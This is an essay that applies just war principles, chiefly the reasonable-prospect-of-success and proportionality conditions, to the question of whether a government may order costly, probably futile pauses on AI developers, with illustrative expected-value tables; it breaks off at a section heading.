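# The ethics of costly restrictions on AI developers that are unlikely to work

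## The question and the principles behind it

Suppose a government fears what the most advanced AI systems may soon be able to do. It has legal power over the companies that build them on its own soil, but little or none over companies elsewhere. It could order its leading developers to stop training new models for a year. The order would cost those firms and their investors a great deal, and would also harm employees, suppliers and the people who would have used the next models, some of them for medical research or for finding flaws in software. The government's own advisers expect developers in other countries to keep training during that year and create most of the same danger anyway. Should the government give the order?

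Much of the public argument over restrictions on AI developers concerns how dangerous AI is. Even if the danger is grave, there is a narrower moral question of when a government may knowingly impose a heavy and fairly certain burden for protection that will probably not come. A measure with no chance of working is hard to defend as protection, and one that will very likely work raises only the usual question of whether its benefits justify its burdens. The hard cases lie in between, where officials put the chance of success at one in five or one in twenty and many of the people who will bear the burden never agreed to the gamble. Rulers have long faced a similar choice when deciding whether to fight wars they would probably lose, and the ethics of war has the most developed set of principles for it.

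The choice became practical in 2026. In September, after a researcher resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and warned of threats to humanity, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that development needs to slow down, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a series of increasingly difficult international agreements. One of the hardest would set a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves. In an essay quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. President Trump refused, saying that China would catch up, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson complained of "fearmongering" in response. Whether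 one country should slow down alone is therefore disputed. Proposals in the US Congress, which the news site Transformer compared in December, would let the federal government block models it considers dangerous.

### Denial and pressure

Governments can restrict AI developers with several instruments, which differ in what has to happen for them to work. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), a report by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty on when states may intervene in another state to protect its people, distinguishes sanctions from military intervention. Sanctions, it observes, aim to persuade a government to act differently but leave it physically able to act within its own borders, whereas military intervention interferes directly with its capacity to operate. Similarly, a measure against an AI developer works by pressure when it makes an activity burdensome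 enough that the developer abandons it, and by denial when it removes the means to carry the activity out.

| Measure | What the government does | How it mainly works |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Charges a developer for breaking a rule | Pressure: the developer can pay and carry on |
| Blocking order | Forbids the release of a particular model in its market | Denial of that market; training and release elsewhere can continue |
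| Export control | Forbids domestic firms to supply chips or other inputs to foreign developers | Denial, for as long as no other supplier steps in |
| Sanctions listing | Forbids its banks and firms to deal with a named developer | Pressure, with some denial where the developer depends on those firms |
| Forced pause | Compels developers by law to halt training or release above some level of capability | Denial if officials can inspect and shut down the computers; otherwise pressure through penalties |

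The distinction between pressure and denial is rough. An export control that a government offers to lift in return for a concession also works as pressure, and a court order to stop training does not itself shut anything down. But the distinction affects what "unlikely to work" means. Pressure fails when the developer values the prize more than avoiding the penalty, which is a real possibility in an industry whose leaders believe that being first is worth almost any sum. Denial can work even if the developer is never persuaded, but it fails when the developer finds another source of what it has lost.

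### The six intervention principles

In orthodox just war theory six conditions govern the resort to force. McInerney, in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, describes each of them as necessary, so that a war which meets five and fails the sixth is still wrong. The Commission used much the same list for humanitarian intervention. In the vocabulary of war and intervention together, the conditions and the reasons for them are these:

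- Just cause. There must be a grave harm to stop, because force does grave harm itself and nothing slighter could justify it.
- Legitimate authority. A body entitled to decide must authorise the measure, so that strong actors do not simply license themselves.
- Right intention. The main purpose must be to stop the harm, since a just cause can also serve as a pretext. The Commission accepted that states will have mixed motives.
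- Last resort. There must be reasonable grounds for believing that milder measures would fail, because otherwise the harm is avoidable. Nobody has to try every alternative first.
- Proportionality. The harm must not be excessive for the good that the measure can be expected to achieve, because being in the right does not entitle anyone to do unlimited damage.
- Reasonable prospect of success. The measure must have a fair chance of achieving its just aim, because harm done for an aim out of reach is harm for nothing.

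Writers use "proportionality" to mean different things. Under the heading "proportional means", the Commission mostly requires that an intervention be no larger, longer or more intense than its purpose demands. That is closer to what philosophers call necessity, the condition that no less harmful measure would achieve the same aim about as well. Proportionality in the stricter sense compares a measure's harm with its expected good. *When Are Economic Sanctions Morally Justified* (Christie, Haydar and Lidén, 2022) explains that this good includes only what the measure may still achieve, and that the wrong already suffered adds nothing to it. A government therefore could not defend a hopeless restriction on a developer by pointing to the developer's past recklessness. That would be an argument for punishment, which has different rules.

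It is unclear how far this applies to measures milder than war. The Commission itself said that the barrier for political, economic and judicial measures can be lower than the barrier for military force. Christie and colleagues argue that economic sanctions must still have a reasonable chance of success, because broad sanctions, like wars, can seriously harm civilians who have done nothing to deserve it. By their reasoning, the condition depends on how much harm a measure does and who bears it, and a year-long halt to a major industry would do more harm than a modest fine.

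### Where the success condition came from

A reasonable prospect of success was the last of the older conditions of just war to be added. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas did not require it. Aquinas's conditions were the authority of a sovereign, a just cause and a right intention. Sixteenth-century theologians added a requirement about the outcome, and Cajetan, who died in 1534, required moral certainty that the just side would win. Political Theology's *The Ethics of a Just, Protracted War* credits the innovation to two Spanish thinkers, Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez, and explains that it was meant to stop a war that began justly from becoming a long and futile cycle of revenge. The Catholic bishops of the United States restated the condition in 1983, directing it against "irrational resort to force or hopeless resistance", but they allowed that defending key values against great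 odds may sometimes be proportionate.

Some writers regard this condition as prudent advice, not a moral rule. Eckert, in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*, argues that it is both. A state that starts a war it cannot win acts imprudently because it invites destruction on its own people, and unjustly because it inflicts destruction on others without any good result to offset it. The point about injustice applies most easily to AI policy, because a government that restricts a developer places much of the burden on someone else. *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War* (2024) suggests abandoning the condition, partly because so little is known about what decides wars that a scientific-sounding estimate may distort moral judgement. Officials have even less history to go on when they estimate how foreign AI developers will respond to a pause.

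The modern principle closest to the case of AI is the "reasonable prospects" test, set out in 2001 by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. Canada had announced the Commission the year before, after the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, asked how the world should respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica if intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Under the test, military force must have a reasonable chance of stopping or preventing the suffering that prompted it, and the consequences of acting must not be likely to be worse than those of doing nothing. The commissioners concluded that military action against any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, or against another major power, would almost certainly fail the test however strong the cause, because it would be likely to start a larger war. They left open the use of sanctions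 and other pressure against those powers.

The Commission expected to be accused of double standards, and replied that being unable to intervene in every deserving case is no reason never to intervene. A government that can halt only its own developers might give the same reply when they complain of unfair treatment. But the reply is much weaker there, because halting one developer may do no good if another takes its place, while rescuing one population does good even if another goes unrescued.

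### Behavioural and protective success

A test of success requires a definition of success, but writers on war have said surprisingly little about what it is. O'Driscoll (2019), in *Nobody wins the victory taboo in just war theory*, complains that theorists use a generic language of success without defining or questioning it. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, shows why the definition matters using Ukraine, whose prospects look very different depending on whether success means retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Eckert argues that success ultimately means achieving the just cause, although in war this usually requires military victory. Harbour (2011), in *Reasonable probability of success as a moral criterion*, also counts morally defensible aims that a state can achieve without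 military victory. The Commission judged success by whether people were actually protected.

A restriction on an AI developer can succeed in two ways. It has behavioural success if the developer changes what it does, and protective success if the risk to the public falls, whether or not the developer changes its mind. Only protective success could justify a costly restriction, and behavioural success matters as a means to it.

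The sanctions on Iraq after its attack on Kuwait can look like a failure by one standard and a success by the other. Critics commonly count them as a failure because they inflicted great suffering and Saddam Hussein's regime stayed in place. Christie and colleagues answer that the declared aims were to stop Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction and from attacking other countries, and that both were met, since the weapons that the United States gave as its ground for invading in 2003 turned out not to exist. The sanctions did not otherwise reform the regime, but abandoning a weapons programme is itself a change in behaviour, and the fact that the danger did not materialise does not prove that sanctions were the cause.

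Suppose a foreign AI developer loses access to the best chips, refuses every demand to slow down, and trains the largest model it can on the hardware it has left. Its behaviour has not changed, but if the dangerous model arrives two years late, and others use those years to repair the software it would have attacked, the public is safer.

The year-long halt in the original question has the opposite problem. Domestic developers would probably obey, since the government can enforce its orders against them, so behavioural success would be close to complete. But the advisers doubt that the halt would achieve protective success. Someone who judged the order by compliance would call it a great success even if the risk had moved abroad undiminished.

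### Three sources of a low prospect

Estimating in advance how likely a restriction is to work is harder than judging afterwards whether it did, and Christie and colleagues show that even the later judgement is contested. Asking why a restriction is likely to fail helps, because the usual causes call for different remedies.

One way a restriction can fail is that the developer resists or evades it. The developer may absorb the fines, contest an order in court until the order no longer matters, or train its models through a subsidiary in another country. Sanctions have a poor record on evasion. The Commission noted that blanket economic sanctions tend to develop holes quickly and deteriorate further over time, especially when monitoring is poor, as it found to be the case almost everywhere. If evasion is the problem, better inspection may make success considerably more likely, as may switching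 from pressuring the developer to denying it the means to proceed.

A restriction may also fail because rivals replace the developer. Even if the developer complies fully, the restriction can protect nobody, because customers, investment and skilled staff move to firms it does not cover. Economists call this leakage. Stricter enforcement at home does not prevent it and may speed it up. Preventing it requires placing a matching limit on the rivals or controlling something they also depend on. If the firms that gain are less careful, the restriction can raise the risk it was meant to lower, and it would then fail both parts of the Commission's test.

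Finally, a court or a new administration may soon reverse the restriction, or the same administration may do so once it feels the harm. A developer that expects this has good reason to keep its staff and chips ready and wait. The civil war in Sierra Leone, which Eckert examines for other purposes, is a parallel case involving the use of force. In 1995 rebels had come within twenty kilometres of the capital when the government hired a private military company, Executive Outcomes, which drove them back and forced them to negotiate. The peace agreement of November 1996 required the company to leave. By the following May the rebels had resumed their attacks, and a coup had removed the civilian government that voters had elected while the company was still there.

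## Whether a defender may fight when defeat is likely

A government that cannot fix what makes a restriction unlikely to work has to decide whether to act anyway. Moral views about the use of force conflict on this question. People tend to admire someone who fights back against a stronger attacker without hope of winning, and few would call it wrong. Yet just war theory, taken literally, forbids a state to do the same, because it requires a reasonable prospect of success.

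The usual historical example is Belgium in August 1914. Germany demanded free passage for its army, and King Albert's government refused. According to McInerney, the chief of staff had already told the Belgian leaders that their army could not halt the Germans on its own. The army was being reorganised and had no heavy guns. By McInerney's account, the resistance delayed the Germans by two days. In the first month there were 5,000 civilian casualties, more than a million Belgians fled abroad, and Germany held the country until the end of the war. Even so, most people who consider the case think Belgium was entitled to fight, and some think its decision to do so was admirable.

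Perhaps they are wrong about Belgium, or perhaps the success condition is a mistake. Alternatively, the lone fighter may differ from the state in some way that matters, or Belgium may have had a chance of succeeding at something the chief of staff was not asked about.

### Other people's lives

Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, argues that the success condition rests on assumptions about political authority and responsibility that do not apply when a person defends herself. She is replying to the many contemporary theorists who treat a defensive war as self-defence on a larger scale. Authority might matter because it allows one person to put others at risk. A shopkeeper who fights four armed robbers risks her own life, and her friends may think her rash without thinking her unjust. A manager who orders the shop's staff to fight them risks the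 staff's lives, which the manager's own courage does not excuse.

Lang (2024) gives a more concrete explanation in *Against the Odds*. Soldiers fight on their superiors' orders. Their role exposes them to danger, but their lives are worth as much as anyone else's, and commanders may not sacrifice them when nobody gains from it. Civilians die too, possibly in greater numbers when the odds are impossible, and an aggressor unscrupulous enough to invade is unlikely to try to spare them. The fighting may also destroy much of what the country would need to rebuild.

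*Revising, or Rejecting, 'Reasonable Prospect of Success' in Just Wars?* (Neilsen, 2023) describes how the philosopher Helen Frowe applies the same moral rules to individuals and states but still accepts a success condition. She thinks that even an individual may not attempt a defence that is probably futile if it exposes bystanders to significant harm. On her view, whether such a defence is permissible depends on whether the defender or someone else bears the harm.

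Uniacke's explanation and Lang's lead to different conclusions only in unusual circumstances. If an army of volunteers who all understood the odds were to fight in an empty desert, most of Lang's reasons would no longer apply. Uniacke's might, since the officials would still be wasting an army on which the rest of the country relies. Real governments nearly always risk the lives of people who did not choose the risk, so in practice both explanations support the condition.

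Neilsen thinks this treats civilians too much like passers-by. The army fights on their behalf, and she asks why they should not decide for themselves if they want to resist against the odds. Lang agrees that popular support may make a difference, as long as citizens have adequate information about their chances. McInerney also wants the support to be informed, and cites two writers who reported that the whole Belgian people stood behind the decision. One of them claimed that no family, however bereaved, would have preferred the German offer. Both wrote during the war, when a country has good reason to present itself as united, so their reports are weak evidence of what the bereaved thought. The reports also do not show whether ordinary Belgians knew what the chief of staff had told their leaders.

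### The bigger the bully

Lang also sets out an objection that occurs to many people when they first hear of the success condition. If a victim may resist only with a fair chance of winning, then the stronger the aggressor, the less acceptable it is to resist. The rule appears to favour aggressors, and it gives them a reason to become so strong that resisting them is wrong as well as unwise. Neilsen adds that it may encourage states to build up their arsenals, perhaps with nuclear weapons, to put their own chance of winning beyond doubt.

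Lang replies that spectators can cheer on an outmatched boxer because the boxer takes the blows, whereas a hopeless war harms soldiers and civilians who may have had no say in it. The requirement of likely success exists for their sake and does not make the aggressor any less blameworthy. Similarly, police who decide not to storm a building because the hostages would die have not conceded that the hostage-taker has a right to hold them. *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?* also cites the political theorist Hans Morgenthau's warning that good intentions alone do not make sound policy, and suggests that asking about success forces leaders to consider their moral absolutes in a political and strategic setting.

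This seems a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but a weaker one to the worry about incentives. Whatever the purpose of the rule, an aggressor has a reason to invade weaker neighbours if it expects them to think they are obliged to surrender. To meet that worry, the condition would have to count resistance's effect on later aggressors as part of what it achieves.

The consequences of surrender also matter. Some philosophers discuss a "bloodless invasion", in which the aggressor wants political control and promises to kill only if the victims resist. Lang doubts that anyone should rely on such a promise, because someone prepared to kill to get his way has already shown how little the victims matter to him, and they will find it harder to resist once he is in control. Lang concludes that leaders should not make decisions that will predictably result in mass slaughter, unless they suspect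 that their people face enslavement or mass killing anyway.

The exception makes sense because people who would die anyway lose less by fighting. Someone who believes that AI developers are about to cause human extinction might claim the same exception for a pause that will probably fail, but it applies only to the extent that the disaster is likely. If the chance of disaster is one in ten, there is a nine in ten chance that the people burdened by the pause would have been safe without it.

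### Resistance as a defence of honour

The philosopher Daniel Statman noticed that hopeless resistance raises a problem even when it puts nobody innocent at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives a version of his example. A group of men who want to kill Wayne have surrounded his shelter, and no help is coming. He could shoot one or two of them with his last bullets, but he would almost certainly still be killed.

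The necessity condition seems to forbid Wayne to fire. Uniacke explains in a later paper that a claim that force is necessary is incomplete unless it specifies what the force is necessary for. If the purpose is to save Wayne's life, the shots are not necessary, because they cannot save it. On this reading, he ought to put down his gun and let the men kill him. Statman thought this result was enough to refute any moral theory that implied it.

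The problem is worse for theories that make necessity part of liability. On these theories, an attacker loses his claim not to be harmed only if harming him would help to avert the threat. Wayne's shots would therefore wrong the men who have come to murder him, and they could justifiably shoot back in self-defence unless some further argument rules this out. Philosophers who separate liability from necessity avoid that conclusion, but they still have to say that Wayne acts wrongly.

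Statman's solution is that Wayne's shots can defend his honour even though they cannot save his life. An attacker who treats his victim as an object threatens not only the victim's life but also his standing as a moral equal, which Statman calls honour. Wayne defends his honour by resisting, so the shots are necessary for a legitimate aim and have a good chance of achieving it. Frowe, who develops the idea, restricts it in two ways. Being treated as someone who may be killed is less bad than being killed, so defending honour justifies less harm than defending life. The victim must also act during the attack, because otherwise the defence of honour would justify revenge.

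Bowen (2016) argues in *Necessity and Liability* that the restriction on timing fails. If the threat to honour arises only when the attacker carries out the physical attack, a victim who can escape the attack can also escape the insult, and so has no honour-based reason to fight. If the threat arises earlier, the attacker has already delivered the insult by the time the victim resists, so resistance can only restore honour. But if restoring honour justifies harm, the victim could restore it just as well the next day, which is the revenge that Frowe wanted to rule out.

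Bowen accepts that defending honour justifies less harm than defending life, and uses this against the solution. He considers a victim who could retreat safely and call the police, but who stands her ground and kills her attacker for the sake of her honour. Bowen is willing to suppose that honour would justify breaking the attacker's leg. To work out how much of the killing that leaves unjustified, he asks how much life a person would give up to avoid a broken leg, and suggests about a month. The victim therefore wrongs her attacker about as much as if she had arranged for him to die a month later, so honour excuses almost none of the killing. If this is right, honour can do little to justify a war, in which armies kill on a large scale.

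Bowen also asks why anyone needs to be hurt. If resistance is meant to express the victim's equal worth, there may be other ways to express it. Gandhi's followers, for example, met the brutality of British soldiers on the Salt March without striking back. Statman answers that a person like Gandhi has overcome his concern for honour, and that this protects him from degradation more than his non-violence does. Bowen replies that if violence is merely the conventional way of affirming honour, people ought to give up the convention. McInerney's doctoral thesis also has a chapter on problems with Statman's solution.

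Other philosophers have tried to defend people in Wayne's position without relying on honour. Some regard futile resistance as a fitting protest against a wrong, or as a way of giving attackers what they deserve. Steinhoff (2014), in *What Is Self-Defense?*, argues that an act need not aim at averting or reducing an attack to count as self-defence. It can be enough that the act resists the attack and makes it more difficult. This argument is about what counts as self-defence, and a further argument would be needed to show that every such act is permissible.

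Any of these proposals might excuse Wayne, who is going to die anyway and harms only his would-be murderers. Belgium is a harder case because, although a man may risk his own life for his honour, a minister who fights for the nation's honour sends conscripts to die for it.

### Success short of victory

McInerney keeps the success condition but changes what counts as success. Theorists usually take it to mean averting or reducing the attack under way. McInerney argues that a war can also succeed by protecting people from later aggression, even if it does nothing to stop the present attack. The defenders may destroy so much of the aggressor's equipment that it cannot invade anyone else. They may show that conquest brings heavy losses, which could deter this aggressor and others. By refusing to give way, they may also strengthen the general expectation that states respect each other's borders.

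McInerney cites the Falklands War of 1982 as evidence that a reputation for resisting matters. Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, said that he had thought a British military response scarcely possible, and 907 people died in the war that followed. The political scientist James Fearon similarly explains that weak states have sometimes fought wars they knew they could not win, as Finland did against the Soviet Union in 1939, to become known as hard to subjugate. Concern for other countries also played some part in Belgium's decision. At the meeting on the German ultimatum, the leader of the Liberal Party called giving way "a betrayal of our duty to Europe".

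It is much harder to tell whether Belgium deterred anybody. Germany continued its campaign, and it invaded Belgium again 26 years later. McInerney admits that successful deterrence can't be observed, and says leaders need only reasonably believe that resistance could protect others. That condition may be very easy to satisfy, since almost any lost war might have discouraged some future aggressor. McInerney does accept that deterrence may be weak or absent in civil wars and humanitarian interventions, or where few others are watching, and that a war that would deter may still be disproportionate. Deterrence also tends to be least reliable against the states that can do the most harm, because they are often the best able to absorb a penalty.

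Neilsen suggests results that are easier to observe, such as pushing the invader part of the way back, fighting it to a stalemate, securing a ceasefire or leaving it too weak to threaten others for some time. These are partial successes against the attack or the attacker, and identifying them does not require guessing what other states would otherwise have done. Neilsen recognises the danger that "success" could come to mean anything, with leaders defining it afterwards.

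Harbour's *Reasonable probability of success as a moral criterion* offers some protection against this. She prefers "probability" to "hope" or "chance", wants higher standards of evidence, and asks decision makers to accept moral responsibility for the costs if they fail. It would also help if they had to name their lesser aim in advance. Before a forced pause, a government might say that it expects to delay the most dangerous models by four months, and explain what it will do with the time. Outsiders could then check whether the delay happened, whether or not four months was enough to justify the pause. A government that promised safety and later pointed to a four-month delay would deserve less credit.

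### What forecasters missed in Ukraine

However success is defined, someone has to estimate its probability before the harm occurs. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, experts forecast that Kyiv would fall within the week. Two days into the invasion, world leaders urged President Volodymyr Zelensky to leave and offered to help him do so, but he refused. Thirteen months later, when Neilsen published her essay, Ukraine still held its capital and was recovering territory. She argues that the success condition, applied strictly in the first days, would have ruled out resistance, and suggests that theorists should perhaps abandon the condition.

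A less drastic essay in Public Discourse (2023) treats "reasonable hope" and "success" as unclear enough to leave leaders considerable room for judgement. It counts Ukraine's survival as already a success.

According to Neilsen, estimates of this kind rely on things analysts can count, such as troops, weapons and money. They account poorly for morale, leadership and the help allies may send once the fighting has begun. Allied help is especially hard to forecast because it can depend on the decision the forecast is meant to guide. Western governments sent far more help once Ukraine had shown it would fight. If Zelensky had accepted the forecast and left, he might have made it come true. The fortunes of Sierra Leone's government changed as abruptly when it hired outside soldiers, and Eckert concludes that even an accurate assessment of a state's power can quickly become outdated.

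It is less clear how much this counts against the success condition. Russia's leaders made the opposite mistake and overrated their own army, so the war does not show that forecasts are generally too gloomy. The Belgian chief of staff was right. Neilsen herself condemns the orders that sent Australian and New Zealand soldiers to inevitable death at the Nek, at Gallipoli, in the First World War. She suggests that the condition might belong among the rules for conducting a war instead of those for starting one. But condemning those orders as senseless requires being able to recognise, at least sometimes, that an attack has no chance.

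Leaders should treat early forecasts as tentative and revise them as they learn more. They might continue if the forecast improves, or stop if losses mount. Lang thinks Ukraine had a principled reason to resist despite the odds, but that its leaders would face hard decisions as expected casualties grew, because political independence cannot make up for every other loss. According to United Nations figures that Neilsen cites, civilian casualties had already reached 18,000.

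Officials considering a pause on AI development have a similar difficulty. They may be right that other countries will ignore it, but some of those countries may not decide until they see whether the first country actually pauses.

### Acting on behalf of others

A country under attack is at least risking its own people's lives to protect its own people. A third country that comes to its aid risks the lives and uses the taxes of people whom nobody has attacked. People will probably call someone heroic for swimming out alone to a drowning stranger with almost no chance of saving him, but a coastguard officer who orders a crew out with the same chance needs a good justification. An intervener likewise needs to justify sending its own soldiers, and it may also need the agreement of the people it is trying to help.

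The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several reasons why a victim's agreement to be defended might matter. The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that the right to use defensive force belongs first to the victim, who must transfer it before a third party may use it. Jonathan Parry argues that nobody may act for another person's good against that person's valid refusal. If a victim refuses help, the rescuer cannot count the benefit to that victim when deciding whether the harm of the rescue is proportionate.

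This becomes difficult when the potential beneficiaries disagree. Suppose a father is beating his five adult children, and only one of them wants a neighbour to intervene. Most people think the neighbour may use force against the father. Parry can agree, because protecting one person is enough to justify harming the attacker. In another of his cases, an aggressor is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside. A rescuer can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Assume saving five people would justify killing one, but saving four would not. Under Parry's principle, the rescuer must then hold back if even one of the five refuses to be saved this way. The obvious objection is that this gives one person a veto over the rescue of everyone else.

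The bystander in the second case has done nothing to become liable. Harming the bystander can be justified only as the lesser evil, which requires the good to be substantially greater than the harm. Even then, many philosophers think the bystander is owed compensation. A low chance of success makes the harm much harder to justify. If the grenade had one chance in twenty of stopping the aggressor, the rescuer would almost certainly kill the bystander and save nobody.

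A regulator who orders a forced pause is in much the same position as this rescuer, although the harm is far smaller, because the regulator would be stopping other people's work to protect the public. Most of the other people a pause would harm are not responsible for the danger. Harming them needs a lesser-evil justification, and there may be a case for compensating them. A reckless developer has less reason to complain, but if necessity is part of liability, even a reckless developer can fairly object to a restriction that cannot protect anyone.

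Appealing to honour also does little to justify a restriction that is unlikely to work. Citizens might reasonably feel that a developer treats them as objects when it risks their lives without asking them. But their government can tell the developer this without imposing a restriction that harms thousands of other people.

An elected government has one advantage over the man with the grenade, which is its authority to impose burdens on citizens who disagree, as it does when it collects taxes. Citizens who would accept the danger in return for faster medical progress cannot accept it for their neighbours. If Uniacke is right, though, this authority is also why the government must care about success. Nor does it secure the agreement of people abroad, who may lose access to useful models without having had a vote.

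A developer that stops its own training while expecting its rivals to continue is closer to the lone victim, although its staff and investors would share the losses. It may be entitled to stop even with no hope of success, because the losses would be largely its own. A government that forces the same developer to stop cannot rely on that justification. It may not need as good a chance of success as it would for a war, but it needs a real chance of reducing the danger.

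## Weighing a small chance of success against a certain cost

The chance of success needed to justify a restriction depends on how much harm the government could prevent and how much it would cause by trying. Proportionality already compares a measure's harm with its expected good, so a separate success condition may seem redundant.

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), Thomas Hurka argues that just war theory doesn't need a separate condition requiring a reasonable chance of success. He thinks any plausible proportionality condition must take account of probabilities, and would therefore already rule out a war with little or no chance of achieving its aim, because the war's expected harm would be excessive relative to its expected good.

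To be independent, the success condition has to work as a threshold, so that a government may act only if the chance of success, p, exceeds a fixed minimum, whatever is at stake. Suppose the minimum is 10%. The rule would forbid a government to delay a model by one week for a 5% chance of preventing a million deaths, which seems absurd. It would not stop a government from halting the whole industry for a 50% chance of preventing a few minor frauds, so proportionality would still be needed to rule that out.

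Officials could also meet a threshold for the chance of success by stating a lesser aim. The same pause might have a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 40% chance of delaying the most dangerous models by a month. The best argument for a threshold is that people who want to act can nearly always imagine a benefit large enough to make a tiny chance look worthwhile. That is a good reason to demand evidence that a restriction could work at all, but it does not justify rejecting a restriction with a 9% chance of success while accepting one with an 11% chance.

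### The break-even chance

An expected-value rule has no fixed minimum. Let B be the benefit if the restriction succeeds and C the cost that it imposes whether or not it succeeds. Let q be the chance that it backfires, and D the harm if it does. In the remaining cases the restriction makes no difference to the danger, and the government has imposed C for nothing. If all the benefits and harms are in the same unit, such as expected lives, the government should act only if

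pB > C + qD.

Dividing both sides by B gives the break-even chance of success:

p* = (C + qD) / B.

Without any risk of backfire, the break-even chance of success is C/B, so a restriction whose benefit would be a hundred times its cost needs a 1% chance of working. If a backfire would do as much harm as success would do good (D = B), the break-even chance becomes q + C/B, where q is the chance of backfire. Success must then be more likely than backfire by enough to cover the certain cost.

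Suppose, for illustration, that a year-long pause has a 2% chance of reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, a one-point reduction would save 80 million lives in expectation, so a 2% chance of it saves 1.6 million. If the pause also has a 3% chance of raising the risk by one point, perhaps by giving the lead to a more reckless developer, that adds an expected loss of 2.4 million lives. On balance, the pause would lose 0.8 million lives in expectation, before counting the harm it is certain to do.

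| Chance of success | Chance of backfire | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Net, before the sure cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 1.6 million | 0 | +1.6 million |
| 2% | 1% | 1.6 million | 0.8 million | +0.8 million |
| 2% | 3% | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | −0.8 million |
| 20% | 30% | 16 million | 24 million | −8 million |
| 0.2% | 0% | 0.16 million | 0 | +0.16 million |

The pause with a 20% chance of success is the worst in the table, and the one with a 0.2% chance still does some good. The net figure also depends on the chance of backfire, so a small chance of success does not by itself make it negative. Critics who argue that a pause will probably fail must therefore also show that its certain cost is too high before they can conclude that it is wrong. If that cost is equivalent to 400,000 lives, the pause breaks even at a 0.5% chance of success when it cannot backfire,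 and at 3.5% when it has a 3% chance of backfiring.

Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance when the outcome depends on how foreign developers and governments will respond. But officials can look for ways a pause might backfire. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists more than a dozen. Work may move to less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security may push it into the military, where there is less democratic oversight. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would have helped. Bostrom adds that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might have good side effects, such as more money for safety research.

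The chance of backfire also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom would prefer that a leading developer use some of its lead to take precautions, because this needs no enforcement agency and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium carries more of the risks on his list, including the risk of lasting too long. A government could reduce that risk by giving its order an expiry date, though a later government could extend the order.

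### Whose losses and which benefits count

The calculation so far counts a life lost because of the pause the same as a life saved by it. Most people do not weigh harm this way. Hurka's later *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) gives more weight to the harm an act directly causes than to the good it produces, and much less weight to the deaths of enemy soldiers than to those of civilians. Similarly, a reckless developer's losses might count for less than those of a patient who has done nothing to become liable. If the whole 400,000-life cost fell on people who are not liable, and their losses counted double, the break-even chance without backfire would rise from 0.5% to 1%.

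The harm from a backfire is harder to weigh. According to the same essay, other people's choices can affect how much a harm counts against an act. If a foreign developer gains the lead because of the pause and then causes a catastrophe, most of the blame belongs to that developer. But the government ordered the pause to protect the public, and blaming someone else does not help the people who die in the catastrophe. For this purpose, D should therefore keep its full weight.

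Some benefits should not count at all. Hurka's example is a war that would lift the world out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. The recovery would be a real good, but it could not make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. The same is true of a boost to scientific research or the satisfaction of soldiers eager for combat. Hurka counts only the goods contained in the war's just causes. Some of these causes, such as resisting aggression, are sufficient to justify fighting, while others contribute only once a sufficient cause exists. He thinks most people would reject a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of women, but would count the end of that repression in favour of a war against the Taliban for harbouring terrorists.

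The 2014 essay adds that some goods may count if they result from achieving the just cause, but not if they result only from the means. If Iraq had seized Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil, the economic benefit of expelling it would have counted, but an economic boost from making the weapons would not have. By the same reasoning, a pause that keeps dangerous models off the market might also spare hospitals from cyberattacks, which would count, whereas lower electricity prices from stopping the construction of data centres would not. Christie and colleagues raise a similar question about the sanctions on Russia, which may lead Europe to invest in renewable energy. They leave open whether this is a relevant benefit or an irrelevant one, like the great literature people sometimes write during wars.

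Hurka excludes far fewer harms than benefits. Damage to the economy counts against a war even though a boost to the economy does not count for it, which he describes as "a thumb pressed down on one side of the proportionality scale". This might be too strict for AI. He excludes economic benefits mainly because they cannot justify killing, but much of the harm a pause does is economic. Lower electricity bills might reasonably offset some of the investors' losses, though they could not offset a delay to a cancer treatment.

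A pause can pass this test and still be unnecessary. Suppose it has a 2% chance of success, no risk of backfire, and a certain cost equivalent to 400,000 lives, for a net benefit of 1.2 million expected lives. Compulsory safety testing might have only a 1.6% chance of achieving the same reduction in risk but cost the equivalent of 50,000 lives, for a net benefit of 1.23 million. Choosing the pause over testing would save another 320,000 expected lives at an additional cost of 350,000, and the pause compares even less favorably if those costs carry extra weight.

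A costly measure needs to be compared only with other ways of achieving the same aim. Hurka points out that the money spent on the Gulf War might have done more good as development aid to Africa, but that this does not make the war wrong. Similarly, officials considering a pause need not show that it would save more lives than spending the same money on malaria nets. They need to compare it with inspections, liability rules and a narrower halt, and to take into account the harm that would follow if those milder measures failed and the government had to act later.

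A government also cannot justify a bad restriction by comparing it with something worse that it would otherwise have done. For this reason, the 2014 essay measures a war's effects against a morally permissible alternative. If nationalising every AI company would be wrong, officials who threaten to do so unless they get a pause cannot count avoiding nationalisation as a benefit of the pause.

### Tiny chances of vast benefits

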